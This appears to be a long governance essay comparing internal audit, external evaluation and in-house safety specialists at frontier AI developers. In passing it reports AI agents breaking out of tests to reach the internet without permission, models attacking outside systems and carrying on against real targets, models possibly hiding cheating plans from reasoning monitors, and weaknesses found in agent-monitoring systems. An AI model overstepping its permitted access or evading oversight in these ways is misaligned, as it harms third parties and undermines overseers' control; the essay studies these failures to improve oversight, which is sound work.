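OpenAI also had technical warnings, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, drawing on the company's own report on the incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same message board, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

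If OpenAI had had auditors whose annual plan covered the monitoring of tests, or if the two employees had sent their emails to such auditors, the auditors would have had months to act. They could have staged a breakout and timed the response. They could also have asked who had the authority to stop a test and on what grounds. The question of authority may matter more, because the alarm worked on 27 June and people responded to it. If the on-call staff had no clear rule for stopping a test, an audit might have revealed this before they needed one.

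An audit that began only when the technical signs appeared would probably have finished too late. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the attack came within about eight weeks of the first sign.

An audit might also have changed nothing, since some concerns about security had already reached the board. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and directors, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One concern was that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its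 most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories.

A formal audit finding is harder to set aside than an employee's complaint, because it has a due date and should return to the board's agenda if nobody acts on it. But directors who agree with management that speed comes first can read the finding and extend the due date.

### A contact for whistleblowers

Schuett also thinks employees could bring their concerns to the internal auditors, though he notes that this isn't a typical role for internal audit. He imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors don't answer to the research lead, so the engineer has more reason to trust them, and they can take the matter to the board. Sensitive details would stay inside the company, which matters if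 publishing them could cause harm.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of companies listed in the US to set up a way for employees to raise concerns about accounting and auditing confidentially and anonymously. A frontier developer could extend this arrangement to safety concerns.

Who reads the reports matters most. According to 杨, OpenAI employees said its president and its chief information security officer made most everyday security decisions. If a company's reporting channel ends with executives like these, a complaint about a decision may go to the people who made it, and the board will hear only what they pass on.

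Even a reporting channel that leads to the board can't guarantee that an employee is safe from retaliation. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, who allege that it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The company denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information (WNYC, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In such a dispute, internal auditors could examine the records and tell the board which account the records support, but they couldn't reinstate anyone.

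### What the board should receive

A useful report to the board is short enough for part-time directors to read and clear about its limits. This table gives invented examples of what each part might contain at a frontier developer.

| Part of the report | Example | What directors should ask |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion, with its scope and strength | Reasonable assurance that two people approved every recorded access to the weights this year; limited assurance on the hacking tests; no opinion on the biological tests | Why is there no opinion on the biological tests, and when will there be one? |
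| Findings, ranked by severity | High: an emergency account opens the weights with one approval. Medium: the company deletes user conversations before investigators can read them | Could the first finding allow a catastrophe on its own? |
| Overdue fixes | A rule for stopping dangerous tests is 120 days late, after two extensions | Who agreed to the extensions? |
| Risks that management has accepted | The head of research will run tests without overnight monitoring until a new tool is ready | Who accepted this, until when, and would we have accepted it? |
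| Limits on access | The auditors could not see the test logs for an unreleased model | Who refused, and what could the logs have shown? |

Directors can probably learn more about how executives behave from the last three rows than from the opinion. A company can have a bad finding in any year, but if the same fix is late for the third time, or if the auditors keep losing access to the same team's records, management has probably decided that the matter isn't important. The list of accepted risks also stops executives from taking a large risk on the board's behalf without telling it.

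An opinion should state its date and the versions of the models it covers. Otherwise, a director might read an opinion on last spring's safeguards as an opinion on the model the company is about to release.

The board shouldn't expect internal auditors to say that a model is safe. A company can meet every criterion in an audit and still release a dangerous model, for example because nobody knew what to test for. Auditors also can't give a meaningful probability of catastrophe, and it isn't their role to decide or recommend whether to release a model.

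A board may have to read several reports besides internal audit's. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can cause "assurance fatigue" and still leave the board believing, for instance, that the safety framework is effective when the company has never implemented parts of it. He recommends that internal auditors, outside evaluators and others who give assurance use the same terms and thresholds and submit joint reports where appropriate. This would save directors time, but a joint report can hide disagreements. If outside evaluators think a safeguard is weak and the safety team disagrees, the board needs to see both views.

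### Directors' legal duty to oversee risk

Directors also have a legal reason to want these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, companies committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Delaware's courts have developed most of the important US case law on directors' duty of oversight.

The duty takes its name from the *Caremark* case of 1996, in which shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company after it had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by setting up no reporting system at all or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring red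 flags. Shareholders have to show bad faith rather than carelessness, and they usually lose.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such cases somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though managers had received worrying reports for years. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

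The 2021 Boeing ruling is even closer to a frontier developer's situation. Two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee oversaw risk, but the shareholders alleged that it concentrated on financial risks, that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board. The court allowed the shareholders to proceed with both of their claims, that the directors had failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and that they had ignored the first crash as a red flag. The case settled for $237.5 million. Neither court found the directors liable, because each was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and at that stage judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true.

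A court could well treat controlling dangerous capabilities as mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model. Regular audit reports on the company's controls would then be good evidence that the board had a reporting system. An internal audit function that looked only at accounts and expenses would help much less, as Boeing's directors found with their audit committee.

The reports can also be used as evidence against directors. Each serious finding is a possible red flag, and shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can often inspect board minutes and supporting papers. A director who reads that one person could take the model weights, and does nothing for a year, will find it hard to claim ignorance. This gives directors a personal reason to act on findings, although it may also lead some to prefer vague reports.

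The duty has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. It mostly concerns breaches of the law, and in a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Delaware court refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. A board that knowingly takes a large but lawful risk with a model may therefore face little risk of liability under *Caremark*. Laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, such as California's frontier AI act of 2025, probably bring more of this risk within the duty. Even then, the lawsuits seek to recover the company's losses, and people harmed by a model can't sue under this duty unless they own shares.

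### Costs, support and the readiness of boards

Schuett concedes that internal audit can fail and that it slows work down. Executives may gain control of the function through informal pressure, so he wants external assurance alongside it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett expects that auditors would have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

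He argues that such a delay would have benefited society and perhaps the company too, since a rushed release can be expensive. His example is Google's chatbot Bard, whose mistakes in a public demonstration preceded a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. This is a weak example for catastrophic risk, because investors were reacting to a visible and embarrassing factual error. They may never notice a poorly done test for dangerous capabilities, so a developer has less commercial reason to delay a release to do the test properly.

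The benefits also depend on the auditors' expertise. Few people know both internal auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. Executives who have never worked with internal auditors may see little reason to support them or give them enough time. For these reasons, he doesn't want society to rely on companies adopting internal audit voluntarily.

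Specialists broadly supported internal audit in 2023, though less strongly than some other measures. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices, and 51 replied. Of those, 86.3% agreed that companies should have internal audit, including 51.0% who strongly agreed, and 5.9% disagreed. Internal audit averaged 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.4 for a chief risk officer, 1.4 for a board risk committee and 1.8 for third-party audits of models. The average across all 50 practices was 1.39.

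The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. It is easy to agree that a company should have an internal audit team when the question leaves out the cost or a delayed release. The result shows that the idea was uncontroversial among these experts, but it is little evidence of how well internal audit would work.

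A survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, found that audit committees are doing more to oversee AI, but that their members' readiness for the task is still developing (Cohn, 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*). The directors who would receive internal audit's reports at a frontier developer presumably have a harder task than those at a company that merely uses AI. The White House accord calls for an independent board-level committee to review progress reports on each company's controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the committee's members can't follow a dangerous-capability test, they will need executives to explain the auditors' findings, and will again depend on the people they are supposed to oversee.

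## How external evaluation differs, and the case for giving it more weight

The board and management read an internal audit report, and a regulator may ask for it, but customers, rival developers and the people whom a model could harm normally do not see it. They have to trust the company's claim that its controls work, or rely on outsiders who have checked. So far, frontier developers have let in far more external evaluators, who test models, than external auditors, who check the company's claims and practices.

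### How the three kinds of check compare

| | Internal audit | External evaluation | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the company's controls work? | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Are the company's claims true, and do its practices meet the criteria? |
| Who wants the answer | The board | Usually the developer, sometimes a government | People outside who rely on the company's claims, and the board |
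| Object | Any part of the company that the charter covers | A model or its safeguards | A system, a set of practices or the whole company |
| Criteria | Company policies, laws and outside benchmarks | Test scores and capability thresholds | A safety framework, a law or a published standard |
| Access | In principle, all records and staff | Often no more than a customer has; sometimes a few weeks with an unreleased model | Whatever the contract allows |
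| Timing | All year, under an annual plan | Days or weeks around a release | Typically once a year; continuous in the most ambitious proposals |
| Who sees the result | The board and management | The developer, and the public if somebody publishes | The board in full, the public in summary |
| Who checks the fix | The internal auditors | Often nobody, unless the developer arranges a new test | The auditors, at the next audit |

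The most important difference between external evaluation and internal audit is the question each one answers. External evaluators test what a model can do, while internal auditors check whether the company's processes work, and a good result on one can hide a problem with the other. An evaluator might report that a model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. That report is of little use if it reaches the release committee a week late, and the evaluator will probably never find out. An internal auditor would trace the report from the evaluator's email to the committee's minutes. But the same auditor could confirm that everyone followed the release process and fail to notice that the virus test was too easy.

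External evaluators also serve a different client from internal auditors, who work for the board. The developer usually commissions the evaluation to help it decide about a release, so it can influence which model the evaluators test, when and for how long. External auditors write mainly for readers outside the company, although the company normally pays them.

An evaluation covers only a small part of what could go wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for misjudging a whole company on the strength of one of its parts. They describe four ways it can happen:

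- The auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier system runs elsewhere, such as an internal research model with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so people no longer use the system that the evaluators tested.
- Every component passes its own test, but the combination is dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it can use many tools in sequence over a long task.
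- The public interface is secure but the servers that hold the weights are not. A thief who has the weights can ignore every safeguard on the interface.

Internal and external auditors of AI companies both lack established criteria to audit against. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that existed before the audit began. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that somebody could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

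An external evaluation also ends, and evaluators who found a weak safeguard may have no right to come back and test the repair. Internal auditors remain at the company and have a duty to follow up. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could give an outside review more force by delaying certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas, though their least demanding option involves no delay.

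### What outsiders get to see

In December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, according to Brundage and colleagues. They could send a model prompts and read its answers. A few had earlier or deeper access, under confidential contracts.

As an example of deeper access, OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited access to its models' reasoning, the text that a model produces before it answers. A model may give the same answer whether it misunderstood a task or deliberately failed it. Evaluators can sometimes tell which from the reasoning, but not reliably, because models don't always write down what drives their behaviour. Once the access period ends, Apollo can't check whether the next version reasons in the same way.

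OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss, one of its open-weight models, for dangerous tasks, to estimate the worst that attackers could do once anybody could download the model. METR reviewed this method and published a summary in October 2025, but it did not have the weights, so it couldn't repeat the experiment. In an auditor's terms, METR could assess the design of the test but had to trust OpenAI about its operation, meaning how the test was actually carried out.

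Outsiders have gained more access since then. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

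The terms of publication have changed as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it and METR set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

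Even with good terms, the public may see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

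An internal auditor can show the same evidence, unredacted, to the handful of directors on the board. External evaluators can reach a large audience, but only with part of the evidence that supports their conclusions.

### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was an exercise on a simulated network, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. But somebody had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet.

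Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the incidents on a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside evaluator whose environment the tests used. Neither knew the environment had an open connection until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs. The earliest incident dated from January. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

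A model evaluation tests how a model behaves. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original runs and altered the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued when the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and had acted recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour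 this serious.

Auditors would ask who verified that the test environment was isolated, and would want the date of the last check and a record of what that person tried. They would probably have found very little. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Either partner could have checked every possible route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the records more carefully afterwards. An auditor does not need a theory about what the model believed to discover that nobody did.

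An audit or an evaluation alone would have missed half of the problem. Auditors could have reported the open connection, and the company could have closed it, without anyone learning that the models would keep going against real targets. Evaluators could have measured that tendency carefully while the connection stayed open.

The case also complicates the argument for simply having more external evaluation, because the faulty environment belonged to an external evaluator. The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, called the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since the same partner had built all four tests. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the testers had deliberately given it internet access. An evaluator that runs an unreleased model without its usual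 safeguards supplies a hazardous service, and somebody should audit its controls. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor each run as it happens.

Anthropic's internal auditors, if it had any working on this, might not have looked in the right place. The company had been running a large security drive since April, and it later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Auditors who took their priorities from the security team would probably have missed them too. They would have had a better chance if they had started by listing every place where an unreleased model runs, including other companies' computers.

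Outside scrutiny led Anthropic to the fourth incident by chance. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across a set of test records that the company's first search had missed, and the incident was in those records. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

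### The argument for outside verification

Brundage and colleagues start from the needs of users, insurers, investors and governments, who want to know whether a developer's safeguards exist and work. The developer can't simply publish everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company's own summary, because self-assessment has worked badly in other industries. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts should see the confidential material and publish a judgment that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

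Much of this argument holds even if a company has excellent internal auditors, because readers who can't see their work can't tell whether the team is excellent or weak. But the case for giving external evaluation more weight depends on outside experts having both real access and independence, and currently they often lack one or the other.

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower measure, the third-party compliance review, in which an independent outside body assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The prospect of a review should itself improve compliance, since research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

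External evaluation could also reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released, and all of them worry about falling behind a less careful company. A credible public finding that a rival is following its framework could reduce the pressure to rush. Internal audit can't do this, because competitors never see the report.

A developer could advertise a "third-party compliance review" for reviews of very different depth. Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist version, in which one of the Big Four accounting firms reads governance documents and the company announces that a review has taken place. In their comprehensive version, a Big Four firm and subject experts also examine procedures, interview staff and study technical evidence, and they repeat the review every 12 months. The public gets a summary report, and the company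 delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

The most persuasive evidence for outside review is that outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with a developer that gave them access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. After reviewing the next edition, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

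An internal auditor might have reached the same conclusions, but the public would probably not have heard about them. The evidence is biased, though, because all three examples come from one nonprofit's work at a single developer, which volunteered. Companies with more to hide are less likely to invite outside evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits can differ so much that a reader learns almost nothing from the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors saw and what they could have missed.

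| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
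| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, incident records, full safety cases, interviews across several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
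| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can investigate anything they find suspicious. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to cheat, as inspectors do under an arms-control treaty.

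The open connection at Anthropic shows what each level of the scale might catch. An AAL-1 team with a few weeks to prompt a model would have had no reason to look for it. An AAL-2 team might have found it if its sample had included Irregular's environment. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring should have detected a supposedly isolated model communicating with the outside world, if it covered suppliers.

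Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if somebody invested heavily and soon. Even an AAL-2 audit wouldn't reveal a secret training run or a determined cover-up. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or could sell them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

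Anthropic's current arrangement with METR doesn't match any single level in the table. METR's ongoing access to staff and internal tools resembles AAL-3 more than AAL-1, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, the authority to examine anything, an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports, and payment from somebody other than the developer. A well-run internal audit function could also have AAL-3 access indefinitely, but it would fail all of the scheme's independence requirements because the developer employs the auditors.

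### The market for AI auditors

Outside auditors also depend on their clients, because the developer usually chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. The researchers also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

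METR is a nonprofit, so it may be under less pressure than a commercial firm to win repeat business. It still needs developers' goodwill for access to their models and staff. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from work on Anthropic.

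METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it can criticise the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a finding but can't make Anthropic act on it, and can't stay if Anthropic asks it to leave. An internal auditor can't compel management either, but it reports to a board that can.

Closer access may make independence harder to keep. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will make friends at Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because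 a million documents are as useless to them as none. Outsiders who get close enough to understand a frontier developer will start to face the same social pressures as its internal auditors.

Being outside the company gives evaluators at least one small advantage. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Evaluators who test through an ordinary customer account may therefore see behaviour that insiders miss.

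There are also few people who can do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, since nobody can properly audit a job they don't understand. Accounting firms know how to gather evidence and write an opinion, but few of their staff can judge a test for scheming. Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research can judge such a test, but they are small and have less experience with formal audits. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm, which seems sensible but would take scarce evaluators away from other evaluations.

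No scheme decides who is qualified to do external evaluations. The White House accord calls for companies to bring in external auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit if companies had to buy it. The gap in the accord is still real, but this commercial interest matters more in judging how to fix it, because strict accreditation rules would favour established assurance firms over the small research groups that probably understand the models best.

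Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals need each other, and cites a new joint product from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI certification company. The product combines a standard SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a start, but testing agents for business customers falls far short of giving an opinion on a developer's controls against catastrophe.

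Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" above it. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the US. The new body could take away the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work. Without something similar, a developer that wants an easy audit can probably find one, and the public will have trouble telling that it was easy.

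Each additional outsider also increases the risk that secrets will leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. They use the same precautions for internal auditors, but outsiders return to another employer with what they have learned.

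### How the two can rely on each other

Combined assurance means coordinating everybody who checks a company, so that the board can see who covers which risk, how thoroughly, and which risks nobody covers. It can save a lot of work. Internal audit teams rarely include a virologist, for instance, so they might use results from SecureBio, an outside evaluator that works with Anthropic, rather than design their own biological tests. They would check which version of the model SecureBio tested, how much time the evaluators had, and whether the developer restricted their methods. They could then spend their time finding out whether the results reached the people who decided whether to release the model.

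Under the IIA's standards, the head of internal audit must record the reasons for relying on somebody else's work and remains responsible for the conclusion, so citing an external evaluator's favorable finding is not enough.

External auditors can also rely on the work of internal auditors. International auditing standards allow this in financial audits if the external auditors judge the internal team competent, sufficiently objective and systematic in its methods. The more judgment a question requires, the less they may rely on the team's work. At a frontier developer, an external auditor could accept the internal team's checks of a year of access logs after repeating a sample of them, but should judge independently whether the company has understood how a thief would steal the model weights.

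The saving makes faults more likely to go undetected. Suppose internal auditors miss a certain kind of fault 30% of the time, and external auditors working separately also miss it 30% of the time. Both will miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If the external auditors accept the internal result without rechecking it, both will miss the fault in 30% of cases, although the board will have two clean reports. If they recheck a random half of the controls, both will miss it in 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5% of cases.

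Even the 9% holds only if the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test environment had no internet connection. If a third team had accepted this from either of them without checking, its sign-off would have added no protection.

Each provider chooses its own scope, so duplication and gaps tend to appear together. In the same month, METR, a security certifier and the internal auditors might all ask the head of security for the same access policy. Meanwhile, the developer's security staff look after the company's network, the evaluator focuses on its exercises, and no one checks the connection between the network and the exercises.

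A simple remedy is an assurance map, a table that lists each important control and records who checked it, when and how. The board could see from any empty cells where it lacks assurance. Each control also needs one named owner. If the control is the isolation of a test environment, for example, the evaluator could verify the settings before each run and the developer's security team could confirm them. Internal auditors could visit the evaluator twice a year and try to make a harmless connection from inside the environment. An external auditor could then review a sample of these checks and report on it publicly.

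Gomez and colleagues favour a closer form of cooperation called co-sourcing. The company keeps its own chief audit executive, who stays in charge of the audit plan, and hires specialists for individual audits. The most sensitive material can stay with the permanent staff, while the specialists work from checklists and answers that those staff have validated. A company can also change the balance between permanent staff and outside specialists as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

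With co-sourcing, the coordination problem also arises within the audit team. The contract should state in advance who will tell the board if an outside specialist finds a flaw in, say, a safety classifier, and who will test the repair. Otherwise each side may leave these tasks to the other. The company also shouldn't use the specialist's firm as an external auditor of the same controls, because the firm would be judging its own work. US law bars accounting firms from running a listed company's internal audit of its financial controls while also auditing its accounts.

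Internal auditors could be most useful to external evaluators after an evaluation ends. They can record every external finding in the same register as their own, with an owner and a due date, and tell the board when a fix is late. If they lack the skill to test a fix, they can ask the board to pay for the evaluators to return.

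## The case for relying on the developer's own safety specialists

Because so few people can judge a frontier model, a developer might rely on the specialists it already employs. Most developers largely do this. Under their safety frameworks, researchers and senior staff judge catastrophic risk, and professional auditors are seldom involved.

Developers rarely argue in writing for relying on their own safety specialists. The most useful arguments for doing so are concessions from people who favour internal audit. Schuett accepts that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice, and Gomez and colleagues accept that auditing the model itself requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce.

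### Why specialists might judge best

To judge a safety test, you need to know what it could have missed. Suppose a developer reports that a new model almost never tries to cheat during training, based on monitors that read its reasoning and found few signs of cheating. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitors' findings could therefore mean that the model rarely tries to cheat or that it leaves its plans out of its reasoning. An accountant can confirm that the monitors read all of the reasoning, but it probably takes someone who has trained such models to judge how reliably that reasoning would reveal cheating.

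Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, and the developer's safety specialists have the best chance of keeping up because they work on the models every day. They can already see confidential information, so the company needn't give anyone else access to the weights. A specialist who finds a weak safeguard can often start repairing it the same day, whereas an auditor has to write a finding and wait for management to respond.

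Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve frameworks offer some support for relying on the developer's own safety specialists. A company that copied the best practice of its peers would score 75% on risk governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while much of the analysis still has to be invented. An auditor would therefore have few established methods to compare that analysis with. They also think the frameworks currently work better for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account. If so, an auditor who checks a framework sentence by sentence may be treating research plans as fixed rules.

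Specialists can also influence releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell from it how often specialists asked for a delay and were refused.

### Who reviews and who decides

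METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that safety policies commonly include plans for both internal and external oversight. Companies differ in whom they choose to do the internal oversight.

OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI, the group reviews one report on whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. It then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’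 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. For EU purposes, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk. Legal and compliance reviews check that the company's risk management follows the framework, and OpenAI assesses the framework itself at least once every 12 months. The framework doesn't mention an internal audit function, and these reviews are the closest equivalent it describes.

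OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework and helps decide what the yearly assessment covers, so it has a large say in whether the rules it maintains are good enough. If OpenAI finds that it has broken its commitments under the EU Code of Practice, it must write and carry out a plan to fix the problem, but the framework doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the fix worked.

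Anthropic gives more responsibility to a single officer. It was the only one of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied to document a role like an executive risk officer. It also uses its Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review risk reports.

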